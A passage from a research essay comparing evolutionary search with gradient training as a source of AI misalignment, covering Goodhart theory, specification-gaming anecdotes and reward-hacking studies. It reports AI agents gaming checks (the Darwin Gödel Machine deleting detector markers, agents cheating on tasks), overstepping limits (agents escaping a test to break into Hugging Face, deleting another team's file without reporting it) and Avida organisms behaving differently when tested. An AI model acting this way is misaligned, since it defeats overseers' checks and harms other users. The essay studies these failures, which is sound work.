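| Heavy tail | 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.06 |

With the heavy tail, searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the top score about tenfold and makes the winner worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) If quality and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of passing candidates falls back toward that of a random candidate as the passing score rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

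These results assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably false in practice. An exploit often replaces the real work, so large errors tend to come with low quality. Without the independence assumption, a light-tailed error does not guarantee safety. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which quality falls toward zero as selection gets stricter, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

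Most candidates gain nothing from a flaw in the fitness test, but a few gain enormously, so the gains are distributed more like a heavy tail than a bell curve. Because evolutionary search selects repeatedly, one exploit can spread through a population until it dominates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

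### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers had long shared stories of evolutionary programs producing results their programmers did not expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of these stories from the researchers involved.

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. His first fitness function measured how high the creature's centre of gravity got, and some runs produced towers that never moved. He then measured how far from the ground the block that started lowest travelled, and some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw one with a heavy head on a long pole kick its foot off the ground and topple head first. This swung the foot, which contained the measured block, high into the air.

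In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. His physics simulator calculated the forces on the plane, cable and pilot, and gentler landings scored better. He expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. This made him suspicious, and when he found no bug in the algorithm, he examined the simulator. The evolved controllers applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

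GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and its fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and the evaluator then gave every program in the population a perfect score. The researchers saw many perfect scores suddenly appear, read the programs, and found that they were still broken.

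Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They randomly changed which objects were edible and which were poisonous each generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every other item. Randomising the order solved the problem.

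Some unintended solutions are good ones. A team evolving gaits for a six-legged robot included the case where no foot touches the ground, which they assumed was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The same mechanism also produced simulated creatures that were meant to jump but fell instead, and a fitness function alone can't distinguish good unintended solutions from bad ones.

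### The evolved radio

Exploits can also use things that nobody considered part of the experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, from ten real transistors. The target was 25,000 swings a second. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search almost nothing to select at the start. The fitness function therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

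Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other high-scoring circuits showed weak signals on an oscilloscope, with frequencies that jumped around. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the circuit board's printed tracks as an aerial. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and over that time the radio signal was steady enough to score well.

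Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed without it.

How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* retells the story as an omen of AI escaping human control and describes the circuit as producing "a reliable sine wave". But the original signal was unstable, and the search had rewarded amplification from the start. The episode is weak evidence that evolution is cunning, and better evidence that a physical test has inputs its designers haven't listed.

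### Stories without a failure rate

These cases don't show how often evolutionary search goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They had no reason to include experiments that went to plan. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are.

Lehman wrote a year later that nearly everyone in the field had encountered reward hacking, but this is little evidence of how often it occurs across runs, since it would include someone who had seen it once in a thousand experiments. Bird and Layzell report how many runs succeeded, but not how many circuits were radios. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the anecdote collection, adds 26 stories, which are also a selection and are mostly about gradient-trained systems.

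The stories are still good evidence that the problem isn't confined to one kind of task or one careless laboratory, but they can't support claims about how common it is, such as that most evolved systems reach high scores in unintended ways.

### When a language model writes the changes

A language model's better guesses can lead a search to exploits as well as real improvements. The best-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

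Zhang and colleagues used it in a side experiment on a fault in the underlying language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. In one log, the model reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's software log special markers whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. The researchers scored each agent on three coding tasks, with a maximum of 2.0 for inventing no tool calls and using real tools throughout.

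In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it hadn't fixed the fault. Its latest modification had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing. Agent 96 had made real progress on the invented results but scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored Agent 114 over it.

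A comment in the altered code describes the change as using a "structured format" instead of text markers, which sounds like ordinary code cleanup. The edit may or may not have reflected something like an intention to cheat, but selection would favor it either way because it raised the score.

The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of exploit was more frequent when they left it visible. That is some evidence that information about the evaluator helps a language model find the evaluator's flaws, whereas blind mutation could not use that information.

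AlphaEvolve can also score well in unintended ways. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, one user reported that it had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a language model had to spread work evenly among "experts", the specialised sub-networks inside some large models. It achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of them zero weight.

### Faster search toward a faulty target

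Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a theorem about a case where a stronger search entrenches such errors instead of eventually getting past them.

Their model reduces behaviour to one number, f, the share of a population that takes action A rather than action B. In each generation, the environment favours A with probability p and B otherwise, and only individuals that took the favoured action reproduce. A population grows fastest over the long run when f equals p. The growth it loses with any other behaviour is its "growth regret":

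p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The environment then changes, and p changes with it. A small lineage already has the new best behaviour and keeps it. The other lineage searches by producing n variants every generation, each of which moves a random part of the way toward the evaluator's target. The evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning moves that variant closer still.

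Under the theorem, if the evaluator's target differs from the true optimum, the searching lineage still improves by the evaluator's measure exactly as fast as it would if the two matched, and more variants speed this up. But its true growth regret settles at a fixed positive level that more search does not reduce.

In the settings from Lo and Zhao's numerical example, the best behaviour shifts from 0.40 to 0.60. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.80. The searching lineage starts at 0.40 with a growth regret of 0.081. With one variant per generation, it typically reaches the true optimum within about two generations, then continues past it toward 0.80, where its regret is 0.105. It ends up worse off than when it started, although its measured performance improved at every step. After five generations it is typically at about 0.75, or about 0.79 with ten variants per generation.

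The population can recover, because real reproduction depends on the environment and not on the evaluator. The lineage with the right behaviour slowly outgrows the other lineage. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs about 90 generations to make up half the population when the target is 0.80. When the target is 0.62, it needs about 11,000 generations, because a small error reduces growth only slightly. In a laboratory where the evaluator alone decides what to copy, this correction doesn't happen unless people check the results independently.

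Lo and Zhao's theorem depends largely on its assumptions. The model has two lineages and no mutation, and every variant moves toward the evaluator's target, so it is hardly surprising that more search gets there sooner. The theorem doesn't establish how often real criteria are faulty, or by how much. But it does show why a rising score and a bigger computing budget are no assurance that the criterion itself is sound.

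### Finding and patching exploits

Practitioners reasonably reply that they find and fix these failures during development, and the record mostly supports them. In the GenProg cases, researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs. Karl Sims, who evolved swimming and jumping creatures in the 1990s, found that some drew free energy from errors in his physics simulator. After he fixed the errors, his creatures evolved legitimate ways to move.

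Patching a fitness function once is often not enough to prevent unintended solutions. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

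Newer systems also reach high scores in unintended ways. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about what a language model should keep in its working memory. The evaluator did not check that programs kept only the permitted number of items, and one evolved program exploited this. The researchers patched the evaluator and reran the test. They later threw out another top score because the program had exploited a different unenforced rule.

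Developers now try to catch exploits earlier. AlphaEvolve's users used a critique program to look for common loopholes before a run, but exploits still often appeared afterwards. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second AI agent read each candidate's code and does not use those with suspected exploits as parents. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends restricting which parts of a program the language model may edit, because letting it rewrite whole files made exploits more frequent and subtler.

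The reply holds when someone can recognise a bad result without relying on the score and does so before it can do harm. Krcah could spot bad results just by watching his creatures. Lehman points out that researchers can debug a fitness function inside a closed simulation, where a mistake wastes only time and computing power. But a robot evolving in an office full of people has to be safe from its first attempt.

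Patching exploits also requires that systems behave the same way when people examine them, which organisms in the Avida virtual world did not. The published cases are only the ones that somebody noticed. Each patch removes an exploit that people could see and leaves any others available, so a search that has stopped producing obvious cheats may have run out of exploits or moved on to less visible ones. People can check for cheating in a jumping creature by watching a video of it, but nobody has such a check for a general AI.

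## Whether evolved systems keep the intended goal, compared with gradient training

A fitness function can be free of loopholes and still select a system with the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with an agent trained to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that learned the goal of reaching doors and one that learned the goal of reaching red things would both get perfect scores. Their behaviour would differ only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

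The red-seeking agent reaches the door, as it was meant to, so its fault is harder to find than an exploit like GenProg's empty list, which anyone could recognise as a bad answer. Because everything the agent does in training is correct, watching it more closely in the same mazes doesn't reveal the fault.

### How often a hidden fault survives testing

Some faults appear in testing, but rarely. Suppose a candidate behaves badly on 1 input in 1,000, and its makers pick test inputs at random from the kind it will receive in use. The chance that it passes all n tests is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 tests and 0.000045 for 10,000, so 10,000 tests are good protection against such a fault in a single system.

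An evolutionary run may test many systems. If 100,000 candidates each have a fault this rare, and so a 0.000045 chance of passing all 10,000 tests, between four and five of them will pass on average. Their scores are the same as those of sound candidates, so the search copies both. If the population also contained ten sound candidates, nearly a third of the candidates that passed every test would be faulty.

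Members of an evolved population are related, so many may have inherited the same fault. If all 100,000 fail on the same inputs and are given the same tests, either all of them survive or none do. The chance that all survive is 1 in 22,000, which leaves the average number of survivors unchanged.

Fairly few extra tests would solve this problem, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. About 16,000 tests would reduce the average number of faulty survivors to 0.01. Rarer faults require more tests, about 16 million for a fault that occurs on one input in a million.

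Faults triggered only after deployment are worse, because no number of such tests will find them. The trigger could be a date after the release, an input longer than any in the test set, or a blue door. If a system passes all of 10,000 tests, its makers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind they tested, but they have no such limit for other kinds of input. The fault may also be common once it starts, since a date, for instance, would trigger it in every copy of the system on the same day.

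The same arithmetic applies to a network that came from gradient training. Only the number of candidates differs.

### The human example

Biological evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. People mostly want other things, and some decide not to have children. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (writing as So8res, 2022) imagines someone offering to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A being that valued genetic fitness for its own sake would think this was the best offer anyone could make it, but Soares expects that you won't.

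Hubinger and colleagues turned the analogy into a general account of learned goals. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Plants aren't optimizers either, since they follow responses that evolved in advance, but humans are, because they make their own plans.

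When a search over designs finds a system that is itself an optimizer, two objectives are involved, the one the search used to select the system and the one the system uses to choose its actions. Nobody writes down the second objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores. Making the second match the first is the "inner alignment" problem, and making the first match what people really want is the "outer alignment" problem. The exploits of the jumping creatures and sorting programs were failures of outer alignment.

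Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when a search would find an optimizer at all. The search has P bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the number of designs still in the running. It can spend them on tuning fixed responses, but it must divide that tuning among N situations that each need a different response. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on finding a system that does x bits of searching for itself in any situation it meets. The total for each situation is

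(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is a million and f(x) is x², a function chosen only for illustration. The best value of x is then N/2. With N = 10 situations, a system that does its own searching raises the total from 100,000 bits to 100,002.5, a negligible gain. With 1,000 situations, it raises the total from 1,000 bits to 1,250. Varied environments therefore favour systems that pursue their own objectives, and general AI would have to handle very varied environments.

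The model applies equally to searches that use mutations and those that use gradients. Hubinger and colleagues class both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as "local search", which moves in small steps to nearby designs that do better. They describe human evolution as only an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Another essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, disputes that humans are an existence proof of an evolved system losing its intended goal. It argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success as measured by reproduction. It also argues that if intelligent species commonly stopped caring about reproduction and died out, there should be traces of them, such as ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs.

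That is a reasonable argument against the idea that a mismatched goal must quickly lead to disaster. It is a weaker argument that humans kept the goal, because an agent can do very well with the wrong goal, as the red-seeking agent did while the doors were red.

### Pope's objection

Writers on AI risk have often used the human example as evidence about gradient training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it is no evidence at all. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that kept it safe.)

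Evolution selects genomes, and a genome only sets up a brain that learns for itself. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one slight change to the species' mix of genes, and everything the brain learned is lost at death, except what culture passes on. Gradient training instead directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour.

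Pope also denies that modern people show what happens when a trained system leaves its training environment. A person who grows up with contraception has been learning in the modern world since birth. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs" of the same design, so they may well develop different values.

To repeat evolution's failure, an AI developer would have to build a learner with an objective that ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process that produced it, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other companies can learn nothing about whether their own cars will explode.

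In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, because people usually understand something of why an earlier case turned out as it did, and the mechanism never carries over exactly. He adds that it would matter if the company with the landmines had also built the best cars in the world. Pope answers that the two situations have completely different causes, however similar they look from outside.

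Another reply is that AI may change. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data, and that the language models of the time could not do anything comparable. If AI systems kept learning by themselves after release, much of their learning would again happen outside the process their developers controlled.

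Pope is right that we can't use the human example to estimate how likely gradient training is to produce a wrong goal, because it is a single case and its mechanism differs in an important way. But the red-door problem doesn't depend on the human example, and it would exist even if humans cared only about their genes.

Pope's objection defends gradient training by attributing humans' divergence from the goal of genetic fitness to a two-level search. The same reasoning counts against some proposals for evolving AI, which also search at two levels. Clune's AI-generating algorithms would search over learning rules and let each candidate learn before scoring it. The agents that Zhang and colleagues envisage would rewrite their own training scripts, so a whole training run would take place between selection steps.

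Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a different reason. Evolution can shape a brain only through DNA, an "information funnel" that has to describe the brain compactly, and a general-purpose planner is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Gradient training sets each weight directly, so it has no such funnel, though a search over network designs could reintroduce one.

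Pope doubts that anyone will find such lopsided searches worthwhile. A well-known two-level method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one, and later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. A developer could also set the inner learner's objective by hand and let evolution vary everything else, which natural selection could not do.

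Neuroevolution that changes the weights directly has only one level of optimisation, so Pope's account of the human case doesn't apply to it. But Pope also argues that "white-box" optimisation gives better control than "black-box" optimisation, even when nobody understands how the resulting system works. Gradient training is white-box because it calculates how every weight affects the error, while evolutionary search is black-box because it uses only a score. Whether Pope is right depends on how much the extra information changes which systems the search finds.

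### How a search without gradients can follow one

Evolution strategies, which score many noisy copies of a network, show how close the two kinds of method can be. Let θ be the list of the network's weights, F(θ) its score and n the number of copies. The noise in each copy is σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. From the scores, the algorithm calculates

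g = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

It then moves the weights a small step in the direction g. Each copy's noise contributes to this step in proportion to the copy's score.

If σ is small, the score of a copy is close to F(θ) + σ(εᵢ · ∇F), where ∇F is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Multiplying this by εᵢ and averaging over many copies gives two terms. The first averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. The second averages to σ∇F, because the components of the noise are independent and each has variance 1. Dividing by σ leaves ∇F.

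A single weight is enough to check this. Let F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², so the best weight is 3, and start at θ = 1, where calculus gives a gradient of 4. Take σ = 0.1 and two copies with noise of +1 and −1. Their weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and their scores are −3.61 and −4.41. Then

g = (−3.61 + 4.41) ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 4.

The algorithm has found the gradient from two scores, without any calculus.

A more ordinary kind of neuroevolution also follows the gradient. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that keeps a single network, adds a small random mutation to all its weights, and accepts or rejects the result. If the network has only one weight and the procedure rejects every mutation that increases the error, half of all proposals are rejected. The accepted ones move the weight downhill by 0.8σ on average, where σ is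 the standard deviation of the mutations, which gives an average of about 0.4σ per proposal.

With many weights, the average movement is (σ/√2π) ∇U/|∇U| downhill, where U is the error. If the procedure also accepts harmful mutations with probability e^(−βΔU), where ΔU is the increase in error and β sets how strict the procedure is, the average movement is (βσ²/2)∇U downhill. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In both cases, the movement also includes random noise. The result is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, but Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence in simulations with larger ones, in both shallow and deep networks.

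Their proof doesn't cover populations of networks that exchange material, or mutations that change a network's structure. It also equates the methods only when averaged over the noise, and noise can lead two runs from the same starting point to different networks that score equally well but have learned different goals.

The noise can be very large. A network with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions, but a population of 30 explores only 30 random ones. Even with perfectly accurate scores, only about √(30 ÷ 7,000,000,000) of each step's length, or one part in 15,000, lies along the true gradient, and the rest is untested random movement.

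This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that blind mutation would damage whatever the tests didn't protect. Researchers have tested this fairly directly by using evolution strategies on a large language model.

### Fine-tuning language models by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, which means further training models that had already learned from a large body of text. When there is a reward but no correct text to copy, fine-tuning is usually done by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, and gradient training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO.

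They used a population of 30, and in each round they converted the rewards to a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models tested. For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result. For one with half a billion weights, they raised it from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning reached at most 0.5%.

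The second task is more useful for judging safety because its reward was deliberately incomplete. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers, and the reward depended only on how close an answer was in length to the shortest correct answer. An answer could therefore score well even if it was wrong or contained no actual words.

They then measured how far the model's behaviour had moved from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to the same text and grows as those probabilities differ. This served as a check on whatever the reward left out. Some of the GRPO runs included a penalty, β, for moving too far from the original model, but the evolution strategies runs did not.

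| Method | Penalty β | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

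The models that hacked the reward gave short answers made of nonsensical symbols. The averages in the first two rows exclude those models, which makes GRPO look better than it was. At similar rewards (0.919 and 0.911), evolution strategies moved the model about half as far from its original behaviour as GRPO did.

The evolved models changed less than the others, which is evidence that random movement in untested directions is not badly damaging. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a language model's behaviour may depend on far fewer directions than it has weights, in which case most of the random movement would have no effect.

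They attribute the lack of hacking to the fact that evolution strategies improve the average score of a group of slightly different networks. Suppose each network has only one weight, the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit gives a reward of 10 within a range of weights just 0.01 wide. A group centred on the exploit would get an average reward of only about 0.04 from it. A group centred on an honest solution that gives a reward of 1 across a wide range would average nearly 1. The search would therefore not settle on the exploit, even though its reward is ten times as high.

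Averaging over nearby networks protects only against fragile exploits. It makes no difference if nearly all of those networks use the same trick, and GenProg's empty list looks like a similarly robust trick. Qiu and colleagues say that their explanation still needs direct evidence. Their comparison covers one task and one model, with four runs for each setting, and the exploit was crude enough for anyone reading the answers to notice.

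It is still a direct comparison of the two methods on the same model and reward, and evolution did better. This is some evidence against the claim that evolutionary search is intrinsically worse at preserving what the tests leave out. It also counts against Pope's view that white-box methods give better control, at least for fine-tuning. Gradients help most when the trainer knows the right output for every input, as in next-word prediction. In reinforcement learning, the trainer has only a score, as in evolutionary search.

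Evolutionary search can also change a language model's instructions instead of its weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, an evolutionary method for improving prompts, in environments with faulty rewards. The evolved prompts contained reward hacks but described them in plain language. Deleting those descriptions before use improved the model's behaviour and kept its legitimate gains. This repair is much harder when the same strategy is spread across a network's weights.

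### How much mainstream models cheat

Gradient training has also produced systems that pass a check without achieving the intended goal. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

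OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol was close at 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%.

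The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all of these models come from gradient training. Google DeepMind's models alone differ by a factor of almost eight. Gradient training therefore has no single level of risk, and knowing that a system came from it is little help in predicting how much the system will cheat. The test included no evolved systems, so the tracker can't show that evolution is safe.

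Low rates on such tests may also understate how often models cheat. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models took forbidden shortcuts in a separate set of cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute treats its measured rates as lower limits because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating.

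The same model may also cheat much more in one setting than another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. On a new problem with no earlier work visible, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

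Vaid studied teams of agents, but the result is a warning for LLM-guided evolution, which works in a similar way. If an earlier program in AlphaEvolve's prompts is an exploit, the language model may imitate it as well as build on it, so the exploit could spread faster than by selection alone. Removing rejected programs from the prompts would then matter as much as refusing to use them as parents.

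### The differences that remain

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky criticized both neural networks and evolved code, and later evidence supports his decision not to treat gradient training as the safe option. The claim that evolution is worse than gradient training has some merit for certain kinds of evolutionary search, which differ from mainstream training in how many candidates they compare, how large a single change can be, and what they start from.

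| Method | Candidates | Size of one change | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Often thousands or millions | Can replace a whole branch of a program | Usually random programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 in a run | Can add or rewrite any part of the agent's code | A language model with a bare scaffold |
| Evolution strategies, as in Qiu and colleagues | 30 a round, then averaged | Slight shift in all the weights | A trained language model |
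| Gradient fine-tuning | Usually one network at a time | Slight shift in all the weights | A trained language model |

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass. Suppose each candidate has a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing a fault in any one test, and a developer tests each candidate 10,000 times. With ten candidates, the chance that any of them passes every test is less than 1 in 2,000. With 100,000 candidates, at least one will almost certainly pass, if their faults are independent. This risk applies to searches that pick winners from large populations. Evolution strategies average their candidates instead. Developers who use gradients take on a little of the same risk when they train several versions and release the one that tests best.

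Large changes to a program are a problem even in a small population. Gradient training alters a network gradually, so developers can test saved versions along the way and may notice a goal beginning to drift. In genetic programming, a single edit can change a program's goal from one generation to the next, and the change won't affect the test scores if the edit is in a branch that the tests never run.

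Jumps also let a search reach more designs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a method moving by small steps can find a design only if scores mostly rise along some path to it, and that a planning algorithm may be useless until much of it is in place. A search that can insert a complete planner in one edit doesn't need such a path. Language models can write planners, so such an edit is more likely in LLM-guided evolution than in blind evolution.

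The starting point may be the most important of the three. A system that begins as random code gets its goal only from the fitness function, so anything the designers forgot to score is left to chance. A language model already has some grasp of what people usually mean by a request, including what they leave unstated. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one by evolution strategies, it kept most of its behaviour even though the reward measured only brevity. Their results therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if someone evolved a general AI from nothing.

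Human text can be a bad influence too, because it includes many examples of people cheating on tests. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a system might learn to predict people by running something like human judgement, including motives, inside itself, and could then reuse that machinery to pursue its own goals. There would be no reason for a program evolved to multiply matrices to contain such machinery.

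## Selection for deceiving the evaluator

### The Avida experiment

The Avida virtual world contains self-copying programs called organisms. According to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), an organism succeeds by growing faster than the others, which depends on how efficiently it copies its own code and how well it exploits its environment. Avida supplies organisms with inputs and rewards those that perform logic operations on them by running their code faster.

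Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to know how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. They might become robust to harmful mutations or just replicate faster. To study robustness by itself, he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the others in the population.

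Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they looked dead. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it in the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards.

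Repeating the test would have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performs it 5% of the time would pass all ten about 60% of the time, though it would gain less speed.

Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

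### Deception without intention

Ofria's screen deleted the fast replicators that showed their speed in the test and kept the ones that didn't, so the population filled up with organisms that were fast only outside the test. This explanation doesn't require the organisms to have meant to mislead him.

Suppose an evaluator screens 10,000 candidates, of which 9,000 behave well, 990 misbehave everywhere, and 10 misbehave only outside the test. The screen removes the 990, so the share of candidates that misbehave falls from 10% to about 0.1%, but the test can't detect any of the 10 that still misbehave.

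If the hidden misbehaviour has no effect on copying, the ten candidates and their descendants will stay at about 1 in 900 of the population, apart from chance. If it brings them 10% more copies per generation, they will make up half the population after about 71 generations.

Selection favoured hidden misbehaviour in Avida because the number of copies depended on how fast an organism replicated in the main population. In a search that copies candidates based only on their test scores, hidden misbehaviour can persist, but selection doesn't favour it. Selection does favour deception if misleading the evaluator raises the score, as it might when the evaluator is a person.

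### Harris's model of self-designing AI

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyses this possibility for AIs that design their own successors. The usual mathematics of evolution assumes small, random mutations that later mutations can roughly reverse. An AI that designs its successor could change almost everything in one step, and its changes would not be random.

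Harris therefore replaces mutation with a tree of possible programs that branches out from one original. Each program m has a fixed probability Qₙₘ of proposing program n as its successor, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier point. People can't control these probabilities. They do control a program's fitness, f, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

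yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t).

Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology is that, without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by the mean. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5.

This guarantee no longer holds when programs redesign themselves. If every program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, mean fitness can fall to zero because there are no alternatives to select from.

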